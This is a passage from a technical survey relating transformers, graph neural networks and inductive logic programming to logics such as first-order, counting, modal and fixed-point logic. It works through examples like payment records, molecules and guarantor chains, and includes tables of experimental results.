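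The score of position j is the cosine of the angle between i and j, minus a penalty of 10 if φ is false at j and j is not the last position. All the cosines are between 0.95 and 1, so the penalty outweighs any difference in distance. The layer therefore picks the nearest position from i onwards where φ is true, or the last position if there is none, and copies the truth value of φ from there. For example, if the record is PMPP and φ is "missed", then from position 2 the layer picks position 2 itself and copies "true". From position 3, it picks position 4 and copies "false".

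A masked transformer cannot use later positions, but it can compute the operator "since", which is enough to express every first-order sentence when we evaluate the formula at the end marker. Our approval rule is "P since R". The layer scores each earlier letter 0 if it is P and 1 otherwise, then picks the latest position with the highest score. The rule is true if the letter there is R. It is true for MRPP, where the layer picks the R in month 2, and false for RPMP, where it picks the M in month 3.

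This construction needs ties to go to the latest position. Lin and Barcelo's definition gives them to the earliest, but *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) states that transformers match first-order logic when they choose the latest.

The translation from transformer to formula works because only finitely many vectors can occur. Three letters and the end marker give four starting vectors. Attention returns one of these four, or nothing if there is no earlier position, so one layer can produce at most 4 × 5 = 20 vectors and two layers at most 20 × 21 = 420, however long the record is. A first-order formula can describe which positions have each vector. For example, attention returns the vector u at a position if some earlier position has u, no earlier position has a higher score than that one, and no position between the two has an equal score.

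Since these transformers correspond to finite automata, an algorithm can decide whether two of them accept the same strings, or whether one accepts at least one string. The worst cases need memory exponential in the size of the transformer.

### Position encodings and rounding

With position encodings, a transformer with unique hard attention can also use facts about position numbers, such as "this position is even". It can recognise records with an even number of months by checking that the last month's position is even. It can also recognise palindromes by treating the positions as if ordered first, last, second, second-last and so on, and checking that neighbouring pairs match.

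But these transformers can compute only functions in AC0, whose circuits have a fixed number of layers. AC0 includes neither parity (whether a letter occurs an even number of times) nor majority (whether one letter occurs more often than another). Knowing whether each month's number is even doesn't help determine whether the number of missed payments is even.

Rounding makes a large difference to what softmax attention can express. Jerad and colleagues study transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. Without position encodings, these models can express only what linear temporal logic can with a single temporal operator, "at some earlier position". They can recognise records that begin with M, because some M then has nothing before it, but they cannot recognise records that end with M.

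Many language models use rotary position encodings, which rotate the vectors by angles that depend on position. If the angles repeat after a fixed number of positions, the model can also express "the position number leaves remainder r after division by m". In conventional rotary encodings, the angles never repeat. When Jerad and colleagues trained models of both kinds, those with suitable repeating angles could still recognise even length in strings longer than the training strings. No conventional setting generalised to longer strings for either even length or repetitions of "ab". First-order logic can define repetitions of "ab", so a simple first-order formula for a rule does not guarantee that a real transformer will learn it.

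### Counting by averaging

If all the scores are equal, average hard attention and softmax both average over the whole string. We can check whether a customer has made more payments than they missed by giving P the value 1, M the value −1 and R the value 0. For PMPP the average is 0.5, which is positive, so the answer is yes. Transformers with average attention can therefore compute majority, which is outside AC0 and cannot be expressed in monadic second-order logic (MSO).

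A counting version of temporal logic expresses the rule as

#[M] < #[P],

where #[φ] is the number of positions so far at which φ is true. (Lin and Barcelo print this formula with "≤", although they define majority with a strict inequality.) Counts can also nest. The formula

#[ #[P] < #[M] ] = 0

is true if there was never a month by which the customer had missed more payments than they had made. It is false for MPPP, because of the first month, although this customer made more payments than they missed. C-RASP, a small programming language based on the same counting operation, lets researchers translate such rules directly into softmax transformers.

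Averaging over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to 0 for large enough n if the number of bits is fixed. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, therefore distinguish two cases. With a fixed number of bits, softmax transformers stay within AC0. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length (about 20 bits are enough to count to a million), they stay within TC0, which adds gates that test whether more than half of their inputs are 1.

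TC0 can also be described in logic, using first-order logic with majority quantifiers ("for more than half of the positions") and a predicate for the binary digits of position numbers. So every transformer in the second case has an explanation formula in this logic that is valid at every length, although the formula may be far too long to read.

Counting makes these explanations harder to check. Transformers with average hard attention and no masking or position encodings can test polynomial inequalities between letter counts, such as whether the number of Ps is at least the square of the number of Ms. No algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, so none can decide whether any given transformer of this kind accepts at least one string.

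### Parity can be expressed but is hard to learn

Comparing counts also gives a formula for parity. The number of missed payments is odd exactly when one of them is in the middle, with as many missed payments before it as after it:

∃x (M(x) ∧ #{y < x : M(y)} = #{y > x : M(y)}).

In MPMM, the M in month 3 has one M before it and one M after it. The formula needs to count in both directions, and the counting logic that can count only over earlier positions cannot express parity. Lin and Barcelo note that transformers with average hard attention and position encodings can compute both counts, and that a softmax transformer with position encodings can also recognise parity.

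In practice, training rarely finds such a solution. In 2024, Hahn and Rofin proposed an explanation based on how sensitive a rule is to changes in its input. For a random string over a two-letter alphabet, the average sensitivity of a yes/no rule is the expected number of positions where changing the letter would change the answer.

| Length of string | Average sensitivity of parity | Average sensitivity of majority |
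|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 21 | 3.7 |
| 201 | 201 | 11.3 |

Changing any one letter reverses parity, but it affects majority only when the two letters are almost equally common. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer whose output is very sensitive to its input is also very sensitive to changes in its weights. If a set of weights computes parity, slightly different weights therefore perform much worse. Training adjusts weights in small steps towards lower error, so it is unlikely to find weights that compute parity.

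Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found evidence for this account. They trained transformers to compute parity on strings of length 8, using 65,536 examples drawn from the 256 possible strings. In five runs, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, while guessing gives about 50%. A limit on expressive power would not explain this failure, since a network could memorise 256 answers. The transformers did learn the parity of a few fixed positions, which has low sensitivity, but for strings of 64 or more letters, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each length.

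### Automata as explanations of recurrent networks

A recurrent network is suited to parity because it reads a string one letter at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is one number h, which starts at 0, changes to |h − 1| after each M and stays the same after P or R. Then h is 0 when the number of missed payments is even and 1 when it is odd. The explanation is an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", in which M switches the state and the other letters leave it unchanged.

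In a trained network the values would be less tidy. Perhaps h is between 0 and 0.2 for "even" and between 0.8 and 1 for "odd". We can still prove that the automaton is right at every length by checking four facts:

- h starts in the "even" range.
- M moves every value in either range into the other.
- P and R keep every value in its range.
- The output is different for the two ranges.

This explanation has an equivalent sentence in MSO but none in first-order logic. Every recurrent network with a fixed number of bits is a finite automaton, because its hidden state has only finitely many values. But a hidden state of 64 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^1,024 possible values, so the automaton is useful as an explanation only if nearly all of its states can be merged.

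Some recent models combine attention with recurrent layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes attention as a way to retrieve items from the input and recurrent layers as a way to track a changing state. It discusses Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters in which recurrent layers replace most of the attention layers. Explaining such a model may require both counting and automata.

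### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared the behaviour of trained models with seven theories of what transformers can do. Four of the theories correspond to classes discussed above: star-free languages, AC0, TC0 and C-RASP. The others concern sensitivity and how much information must pass between positions. The researchers worked out whether each theory classed each of 19 tasks as easy or hard, and then ran three experiments.

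1. They trained small transformers with four layers on strings of lengths from 8 to 256 and tested them on new strings of the same length.
2. They trained transformers on lengths from 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256. They tried three model sizes with nine position encodings each, and trained every combination five times.
3. They tested five pretrained language models on lengths up to 128, with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

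A model counted as solving a task at a given length if it scored at least 90% on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. If guessing is right half the time, the threshold is 95% accuracy. A task counted as easy if one run succeeded, so the results show what training can find, not how often it does so.

| Task | Star-free theory | C-RASP theory | Learned at the training length | Carried over to longer strings |
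|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | hard | easy | yes | yes |
| Parity | hard | hard | no | no |
| Balanced brackets, nested at most four deep | easy | easy | yes | no |
| Balanced brackets, nested to any depth | hard | easy | no | yes |
| Copy the letter that followed the last occurrence of the current one | easy | hard | yes | yes |

The fourth row looks contradictory because the first experiment used only one design, while the second used 27. In the second, one run of one design succeeded. That design had no position encoding apart from a marker at the start of the string, which suits a rule that only counts brackets.

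The next table gives the number of outcomes that each theory matched. The last row is the score from calling every task hard.

| Prediction | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer strings (16 tasks) | Pretrained language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| "Hard" every time | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best among the four logic and circuit theories in each experiment, but on longer strings the star-free theory did no better than predicting that every task is hard. For the pretrained models, that baseline beat every theory, because the models solved only two of the 17 tasks. They failed even on majority at length 128, which small transformers had learned. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that pretraining data, how models split text into tokens, and training on many tasks at once also matter.

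The two rules from the payment record show that a richer logic is not automatically better for explaining transformers. The trained transformers learned majority but not parity, and parity is the only one of the two that MSO can express. Majority requires comparing two counts, which first-order logic cannot do here, and adding quantification over sets does not make it possible.

However, counting alone is not enough. C-RASP wrongly classed the copying task as hard because its attention gives every earlier position the same weight and cannot identify where a particular letter last occurred. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that for a family of lookup tasks with size parameter m, a C-RASP program needs length at least about 2^m/m, while a single softmax attention head needs width only proportional to m. An explanation in pure counting logic could therefore be exponentially larger than the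 mechanism it explains.

### Writing out intermediate steps

All these limits apply to a transformer that answers immediately. A model that reasons step by step writes intermediate text and reads it back before answering. To compute parity, it can write a mark for each month, 1 if the number of missed payments so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For MPMM the marks are 1, 1, 0, 1. Each mark depends only on the previous one and one letter of the record, so every step is simple even though no first-order formula can express the whole calculation. The marks also identify the set that must exist for the MSO sentence for parity to be true.

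Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise how the limits change with the number of steps, for models whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length n.

| Number of intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| proportional to log n | nothing outside TC0 |
| proportional to n | every linear-time function, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| polynomial in n | exactly the polynomial-time problems |
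| unlimited | anything a computer can |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because it limits how many different texts the model can write. With an input of length 1,024, ten steps that each write 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 texts. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses this limit to build a circuit that checks all possible texts in parallel, using only two extra layers.

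A polynomial number of steps gives exactly the power of first-order logic with a least fixed-point operator, since strings are ordered. The operator works by repetition, so it is a natural way to describe a model that repeatedly applies the same network to its own output. With reasoning turned on, the older model GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks up to length 128, but not binary addition, the bracket tasks or one lookup task. The researchers attribute the bracket failures to the answer format.

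Proving that a transformer needs these steps is harder. Suppose each letter of a string stands for a particular shuffle of five cards, and we ask whether the cards end up in their original order. An automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cards, can answer this, so MSO can express it. A transformer can answer it by writing down the order after every shuffle. Without intermediate steps, a transformer within TC0 cannot answer it for strings of every length if TC0 is smaller than NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve when each gate has at most a fixed number of inputs.

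In November 2026, it was still unknown whether TC0 is smaller than NC1. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), proving that a specific problem lies outside TC0 is a central open problem. In *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (3 November 2026), Göller and Manuel note that if the two classes differ, some regular language separates them, but they know of no proof that the classes differ. This could change soon. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and had shown that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

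## Graph neural networks: neighbours, counting and reachability

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms in a molecule or the accounts in a payment network. The domain is the set of nodes, and E(x, y) means there is an edge from x to y. Each node starts with a vector that represents its labels. In each layer, every node aggregates its neighbours' vectors into one, usually by taking their sum, maximum or mean, and combines the result with its own vector. This process is called message passing. After the last layer, the network outputs yes or no for each node.

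Explanations of a graph neural network's answers need quantifiers. A loan applicant has a fixed list of features, so a propositional formula can name each one, but an atom's neighbours vary in number and have no fixed names. For example, "atom x has a neighbour that is oxygen" is written ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ Oxygen(y)).

### Reading a formula off a layer

Leaving out the hydrogen atoms, acetic acid has a first carbon with a bond to a second carbon, which also has bonds to two oxygens. Suppose a network's first layer computes

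h(x) = clip(number of oxygen neighbours of x − 1),

where clip turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. The second layer computes clip(c(x) + h(x) − 1), where c(x) is 1 for carbon and 0 for anything else.

| Atom | Oxygen neighbours | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second carbon | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Either oxygen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first layer gives 1 exactly when an atom has at least two oxygen neighbours, and the second layer computes "and". The network's formula is therefore

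Carbon(x) ∧ ∃≥2 y (E(x, y) ∧ Oxygen(y)),

where ∃≥2 is the counting quantifier "there are at least two".

Graded modal logic builds formulas from labels such as Carbon(x), using "not", "and" and ∃≥N y (E(x, y) ∧ φ(y)), which means "at least N neighbours of x satisfy φ", where φ is another such formula. Basic modal logic allows only N = 1. Every quantifier ranges over the neighbours of the current node, so a formula of quantifier rank 2 can describe only nodes at most two steps from x.

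Trained weights are rarely this tidy. Suppose a layer accepts an atom when

0.6 · (oxygen neighbours) + 0.4 · (nitrogen neighbours) > 1.1.

An atom is accepted if its neighbours include two oxygens, three nitrogens, or one oxygen and two nitrogens. Every accepted atom has at least one of these combinations, so joining the three conditions with "or" gives an exact formula.

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) proved that the first-order node properties that message-passing networks can express are exactly those definable in graded modal logic. The networks have a fixed number of layers and may use any aggregation and combination functions. The theorem covers only properties that a first-order formula can define, and some networks compute properties that no such formula defines.

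### More p-neighbours than q-neighbours

If we change the weights in the last example to 1 and −1 and the threshold to 0, the layer accepts an atom when it has more oxygen neighbours than nitrogen neighbours. If no atom has more than four neighbours, this still has a first-order formula with two cases:

- at least one oxygen neighbour and no nitrogen neighbour, or
- at least two oxygen neighbours and at most one nitrogen neighbour.

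In a payment network, an account can have thousands of neighbours. Suppose a graph neural network layer compares the number of flagged neighbours with the number of cleared ones. No single first-order formula expresses "more flagged than cleared" for every possible number of neighbours, for the same reason that none expresses "more As than Bs". *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, "twice as many neighbours with one label as with another", which a graph neural network can test but graded modal logic cannot express.

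Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* that if a network with a fixed number of layers expresses a property that monadic second-order logic (MSO) can also express, then first-order logic can express it too. MSO adds quantification over sets of nodes, but for these networks that never makes an exact explanation possible when there isn't already one in first-order logic.

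Comparing counts does help. The rule becomes

#{y : E(x, y) ∧ Flagged(y)} > #{y : E(x, y) ∧ Cleared(y)}.

Modal logic with Presburger quantifiers allows linear inequalities between counts of neighbours. Benedikt and colleagues showed in 2024 that this logic has the same expressive power as graph neural networks with sum aggregation and bounded activation functions, such as clip, according to *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026). *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for turning formulas of another counting logic, K#, into graph neural networks.

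The negative weight caused the difficulty. A monotonic network has no negative weights, and its aggregation and activation functions never decrease when their inputs increase. Adding nodes, edges or labels can therefore never change its answer from yes to no. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) proves that monotonic networks express exactly the properties that graded modal logic can express with "and", "or" and "at least N neighbours", but without "not". If the networks use only maximum aggregation, N is always 1.

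This holds even for sum aggregation, which can count without limit. The proof generalises the list of three combinations in the oxygen and nitrogen example. The output of a network with L layers for a given node depends only on the tree of paths of length up to L that start at that node. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau show that in any infinite sequence of trees of limited height, some tree fits inside a later one. So there are only finitely many smallest accepted trees, and a formula can describe each one and join the descriptions with "or".

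Limiting how far the network can count also keeps it within first-order logic. In *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025) call an aggregation function k-bounded if it treats more than k copies of a vector as k copies. Taking the maximum is 1-bounded. Summing only the k largest values is k-bounded, while the ordinary sum and the mean are not bounded for any k. In a network with bounded aggregation, only finitely many vectors can occur, however large the graph is, and every such network has an equivalent first-order formula.

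Floating-point numbers impose a bound of this kind in practice. If a computer keeps two significant digits and adds up 1s one at a time, the total stops at 100, because 101 rounds back to 100. With standard 32-bit numbers it stops at 16,777,216. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that any floating-point sum is bounded if the computer adds the numbers in increasing order. So a network that compares flagged with cleared neighbours has a first-order formula once we account for rounding, but the formula could need millions of cases. The counting formula is a much better explanation because it is one line long and correct until rounding interferes.

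### Rings and distant nodes

Message passing also misses some simple first-order properties. Compare a ring of six carbon atoms with two separate rings of three. In both, every atom is a carbon with two carbon neighbours, each of which has two carbon neighbours, and so on. The trees of paths are identical, so every message-passing network gives the same answer for all of these atoms. But the first-order formula

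∃y ∃z (E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(z, x))

is true only in the rings of three.

*Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (Luo and Virtema, 2026) describes networks that pass messages through larger patterns, such as triangles, instead of single edges. For any choice of patterns, it defines a matching modal logic whose quantifiers count occurrences of the pattern around a node. The match is exact when the networks count only up to a fixed bound.

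Distance also limits what a graph neural network can express. Information travels only one edge per layer, which prevents the network from checking properties such as "x is red and some node is blue" on every graph. In a line of red nodes with more edges than the network has layers, changing the node at one end to blue cannot affect the output at the other end. Many networks therefore include a global readout, which aggregates the vectors of all nodes in each layer and makes the result available to every node.

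The natural logic for comparison is two-variable logic with counting, or C². It allows counting quantifiers over the whole domain, but its formulas can use only two variables, x and y. They can use each variable more than once, as in

Carbon(x) ∧ ∃y (¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x (E(y, x) ∧ Oxygen(x))).

This means that x is a carbon and that some atom without a bond to x (possibly x itself) has at least two oxygen neighbours. The second x is a new choice of atom. A network with readout can check the formula by counting the atoms with at least two oxygen neighbours, first in the whole graph and then among the neighbours of x. If the first count is higher, at least one such atom has no bond to x. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with readout can express every C² formula.

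They also trained networks to recognise "x is red and some node is blue" on line-shaped graphs. One layer with readout reached 100% accuracy. Networks with seven layers and no readout reached only 89.2% on their training data, where always answering "no" would give about 80%. A property that nested three quantifiers over non-neighbours was much harder to learn, although a C² formula defines it. The best networks with readout reached 81.7% in training, and the most accurate of these reached 74.8% on larger graphs. On a real dataset of protein interactions, readout did not help. The F1 score was 95.4 with readout and 97.5 without it.

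### First-order properties beyond C²

Hauke and Wałęga (2025) showed in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* that C² does not cover all the first-order properties that networks with readout can express, a question Barceló and colleagues had left open. Their example is the property that a graph's directed edges form a strict linear order, meaning that the nodes can be arranged in a row with an edge from each node to every later one and no other edges. The usual first-order definition uses three variables to state transitivity (if there are edges from x to y and from y to z, then there is one from x to z). Hauke and Wałęga proved that no C² formula can define the property, because any such formula has a fixed depth and counts only up to a fixed number, so it cannot distinguish some long order from a graph that is not an order.

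The network counts incoming edges instead of checking transitivity. It computes 10^n for each node, where n is the node's number of incoming edges. Then, for each node, it adds up these values over the nodes that have edges into it.

| Position in the order | Incoming edges | 10^n | Sum over the nodes they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000 | 111 |

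The readout checks that all the numbers in the third column are different and that each sum consists of exactly n ones, and only a strict linear order passes both checks.

Funk and Kojelis proved that a graph neural network can recognise strict linear orders using ordinary sums and ReLU neurons, without powers of ten, which are unusual in neural networks. A graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step paths. With three nodes, a strict linear order has three edges and one two-step path. Reversing the edge from the first node to the last creates a cycle, which still has three edges but has three two-step paths. A six-layer network can compute and compare these numbers.

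This extra power depends on unlimited counting of neighbours. Funk and Kojelis prove that the first-order properties these networks can express are exactly those of graded modal logic with global counting if the graphs have bounded degree (a fixed limit on each node's number of neighbours) or the aggregation over neighbours is bounded. This logic adds "at least N nodes in the graph satisfy φ" to graded modal logic. The bounded-degree result suits molecules and road networks. Without either limit, nobody knows which logic matches networks with sum aggregation and readout.

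If both aggregation and readout are bounded, the results of Cuenca Grau and colleagues cover all properties, not only first-order ones. The results also cover networks that aggregate separately over a node's non-neighbours.

| Network | 1-bounded aggregation | k-bounded aggregation, for any k |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | basic modal logic | graded modal logic |
| With readout | basic modal logic with "some node in the graph" | graded modal logic with global counting |
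| With separate aggregation over non-neighbours | first-order logic with two variables | C² |

### Node identifiers

In many real graphs, every node has a unique identifier, such as an account number or a position in space. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) examines what networks can express with these identifiers if their answers must not depend on which node has which identifier.

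A network with maximum aggregation needs identifiers to distinguish one neighbour from two otherwise identical ones. It can compare the highest and lowest identifiers among the neighbours, which differ exactly when there are at least two. But this difference may be tiny, and identifiers add nothing to what the network can express if its combination functions are continuous and it must output a positive number for "yes" and a negative one for "no", never 0.

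With arbitrary combination functions, every property that networks with maximum aggregation can express this way can be written in order-invariant first-order logic, where formulas may refer to an order on the nodes as long as the answer is the same for every order. Networks with sum aggregation and arbitrary combination functions can express every property that depends only on a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance, including whether the node belongs to a triangle. It is an open question whether identifiers add expressive power when networks use sum aggregation and their combination functions are ordinary ReLU networks.

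### Recurrent graph networks

A recurrent graph network repeats the same layer with no fixed limit on the number of rounds, so it can express reachability. Let E(x, y) mean that x is a guarantor for y, and suppose a bank wants to find everyone whose chain of guarantees leads to a borrower who has missed a payment. Each person starts with the number 1 if they have missed a payment and 0 if not. In each round, a person's number becomes 1 if anyone they guarantee has a 1. If Eve guarantees Finn, Finn guarantees Gita, and only Gita has missed a payment, Finn's number changes to 1 in the first round and Eve's in the second.

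Ahvonen and colleagues study networks that accept a node as soon as its vector enters a specified set. With floating-point numbers, these networks have exactly the power of the graded modal substitution calculus. A program in this logic gives each variable a starting formula and an update rule. The program for the bank's question is

- start: X(x) is Missed(x);
- update: X(x) becomes ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ X(y)).

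It accepts x if X(x) is true in at least one round.

Graph neural networks that use real numbers and arbitrary functions correspond to finite or infinite lists of graded modal formulas joined by "or". These networks can express properties that no computer can decide, so the correspondence gives an upper limit on what message passing could do and does not describe any real network.

MSO is the standard of comparison because it can express reachability and many other graph properties. Ahvonen and colleagues proved that networks with real numbers, networks with floating-point numbers and programs of the substitution calculus can express the same MSO properties. Every MSO property that such a network expresses therefore has an exact explanation as a finite program. *Graph neural networks and MSO* (2025) gives another proof, which translates MSO formulas into message-passing automata that agree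 with them on trees.

But MSO and these networks can each express properties that the other cannot. A network can check whether all chains of guarantees from a person end after the same number of steps, which no MSO formula can express. The network first selects the people who guarantee nobody. Each later round selects the people who guarantee at least one person and whose borrowers were all selected in the previous round. MSO can express "no chain of guarantees leads to a missed payment", but these networks cannot. They can accept when they find a missed payment, but they cannot detect when the search is complete.

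In *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus*, Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues (2025) add a stopping rule under which the network halts and gives its answers once every node signals that it is ready. They prove that these networks can express every formula of the graded μ-calculus, which is graded modal logic with fixed-point operators. A least fixed point is computed by growing a set from empty, as in reachability, and a greatest fixed point by shrinking the set of all nodes, as in "no chain leads to a missed payment". The network does not need the size of the graph as an input, and the number of rounds is polynomial in that size. Recent work suggests that, among the properties MSO can express, the graded μ-calculus can also express every property that these networks can.

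### Extracting rules from the weights

These theorems show that a formula exists, but someone still has to find it. For monotonic networks, the formula can take the form of "if ... then" rules in the database language Datalog. The condition "at least two oxygen neighbours" becomes

if E(x, y), E(x, z), Oxygen(y), Oxygen(z) and y ≠ z, then accept x.

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau note that these rules are tree-shaped and non-recursive, and that the rules for networks that use only maximum aggregation do not need conditions such as y ≠ z.

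*Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation* (Bonet, 2026) presents one program that turns certain recurrent networks into formulas and another that turns formulas into networks. The networks use 1-bounded aggregation, such as the maximum, and their vectors must settle to finitely many final values. Further conditions ensure that a node's final value depends only on its label and its neighbours' final values. One can check some of these conditions from the weights, for example by showing that each round brings any two vectors closer by a fixed factor. Some existing networks enforce this property during training.

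The program can then write the network as a table. The table below is for a version of the guarantor network that takes the maximum over the people someone guarantees.

| Missed payments | Guarantees nobody | Highest value among those they guarantee is 0 | Highest value among those they guarantee is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A person's value is 1 if they have missed a payment or if they guarantee someone whose value is 1. Applying this rule repeatedly from the starting values computes reachability, and the extracted formula is a fixed-point formula that uses the same rule.

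The formula's length is proportional to the size of the table. With 3 labels and 10 possible final values, a table with a row for every set of neighbours' values has 3,072 entries. If the values have a linear order and only the highest one matters, 33 entries are enough.

Suppose the final values also have an order in which they never decrease from round to round, and higher values at a node's neighbours never lower its own. The networks then express exactly the Boolean combinations of properties of the form "some path leads to a node of a certain kind" or "every path stays among nodes of a certain kind". They cannot express a property that nests one of these forms inside the other, such as "some path leads to a node where an endless path of red nodes begins". The network would have to find the endless red paths before it could search for a way to reach them, and it cannot detect when the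 first step is complete.

For networks that meet the conditions, the formula agrees with the network on every graph, so, unlike with Logic Explained Networks, there is no need to estimate its fidelity on test data. But an ordinary trained network may not meet these conditions. Networks with a fixed number of layers and 1-bounded aggregation always have an exact formula, which Bonet constructs by describing every type of node that the layers could distinguish. For a directed graph with two labels, there are 8 types after one layer, 512 after two and 2^513 after three, a number with 155 digits. Bonet relates this growth to the very large rule sets that earlier researchers extracted from similar networks.

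## Explanations that use higher-order logic

Some methods quantify over predicates to find explanations. Most of them come from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning. The learner is given background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for "if ... then" rules that, together with the background facts, imply every positive example and no negative one. If the examples are a trained model's decisions, the rules are an explanation formula for them. In the experiments below, the examples come from a known rule rather than a network, so the results measure how well the search works.

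### Metarules and invented predicates

A metarule is a rule with variables in place of predicates. The "chain" metarule is

P(x, y) if Q(x, z) and R(z, y).

Written in full, the metarule begins "there are predicates P, Q and R such that, for all x, y and z", and learning means finding suitable values for P, Q and R. For example, the metarule defines "grandparent" when P is Grandparent and both Q and R are Parent. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (Cropper, Morel and Muggleton, 2019) describes how the learner Metagol finds such values.

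1. It tries to prove a positive example from the background facts.
2. If that fails, it matches the example with the left side of a metarule, chooses predicates for the variables and tries to prove the right side.
3. It saves these choices and reuses them for the other examples.
4. If the finished rules also imply a negative example, it goes back and makes different choices.

Metagol tries one rule first and allows more only when it has to, so the first answer it finds has the fewest rules.

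Suppose the background facts use Mother and Father but not Parent. The chain metarule then needs four rules for "grandparent", one for each combination of mothers and fathers. A learner can do better by inventing a predicate, an example that *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) also uses:

- Inv(x, y) if Mother(x, y)
- Inv(x, y) if Father(x, y)
- Grandparent(x, y) if Inv(x, z) and Inv(z, y).

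These rules have 7 literals (a literal is a predicate with its arguments), compared with 12 in the four chain rules. But the reader has to work out that "Inv" means "parent", which gets harder when one invented predicate depends on another.

Inventing a predicate in this way adds no expressive power, because we can replace Inv with its definition wherever it occurs. "x is active if x has an edge to y, y has an edge to z, and z's score is above a threshold" is an ordinary first-order rule. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) describes such rules as impossible to represent without an invented predicate, but that restriction must come from the format of the rules that the learner searches.

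Recursion does add power. Cropper and colleagues suggest this definition for future learners:

- Closure(P, x, y) if P(x, y)
- Closure(P, x, y) if P(x, z) and Closure(P, z, y).

When P is Guarantor, the two rules define chains of guarantees of any length, which no first-order formula can do. They can do this because a logic program applies its rules until they produce nothing new, like a fixed-point operator. The rules would still define these chains if we wrote Guarantor in place of P throughout. The variable P only lets us write the definition once and use it for every relation. Researchers in this field call a program without variables like P "first-order" even when it is recursive.

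### Program length and learning time

Cropper and colleagues gave Metagol some higher-order definitions to use. One of them, Map(A, B, F), means that applying F to each element of list A gives list B. Their first example is a program that decrypts messages by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet, so that "mphjd" becomes "logic". A first-order program has to work through the list itself and needs 12 literals. The higher-order program needs 6:

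- Decrypt(A, B) if Map(A, B, Inv)
- Inv(a, b) if a has number c in the alphabet, d comes just before c, and b is the letter with number d.

The learner invents Inv while trying to prove that Map holds. Shorter programs are easier to find because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of rules. With m metarules, p predicates, and v predicate variables to fill in each rule, there are at most (m · p^v)^n programs with n rules. When each rule has at most two conditions, the figures for decryption are as follows.

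| | First-order | Higher-order |
|---|---|---|
| Metarules | 4 | 5 |
| Predicates | 6 | 7 |
| Predicate variables per rule | 3 | 4 |
| Rules needed | 7 | 3 |
| Candidate programs, at most | 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^12 |

(The paper rounds the last number up to 10^13.) Each higher-order rule has more possible forms, but the program needs so few rules that the search space is about 200 million times smaller. Cropper and colleagues also prove a condition under which a higher-order learner needs fewer examples. If both programs use the same metarules and predicates, and each higher-order rule has one extra predicate variable, the higher-order program must have fewer than three quarters as many rules as the first-order one. This example meets the condition because the higher-order program has three sevenths as many.

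The experiments compared the two versions of Metagol on four tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per program. One task was to learn a chess strategy that moves every pawn to the last rank and leaves the other pieces alone. The first-order program for this strategy has 12 rules, and Metagol could not find it in time, so its accuracy stayed close to chance. The higher-order program has 3 rules, and the extended version usually found it within two seconds. Its accuracy approached 100% after about six examples. On the task of dropping the last letter of every word in a list, the extended version reached 100% accuracy after two examples, while the first-order version learned nothing. Higher-order definitions do not help every search method, since a different learner, HEXMIL, found no decryption program with or without them.

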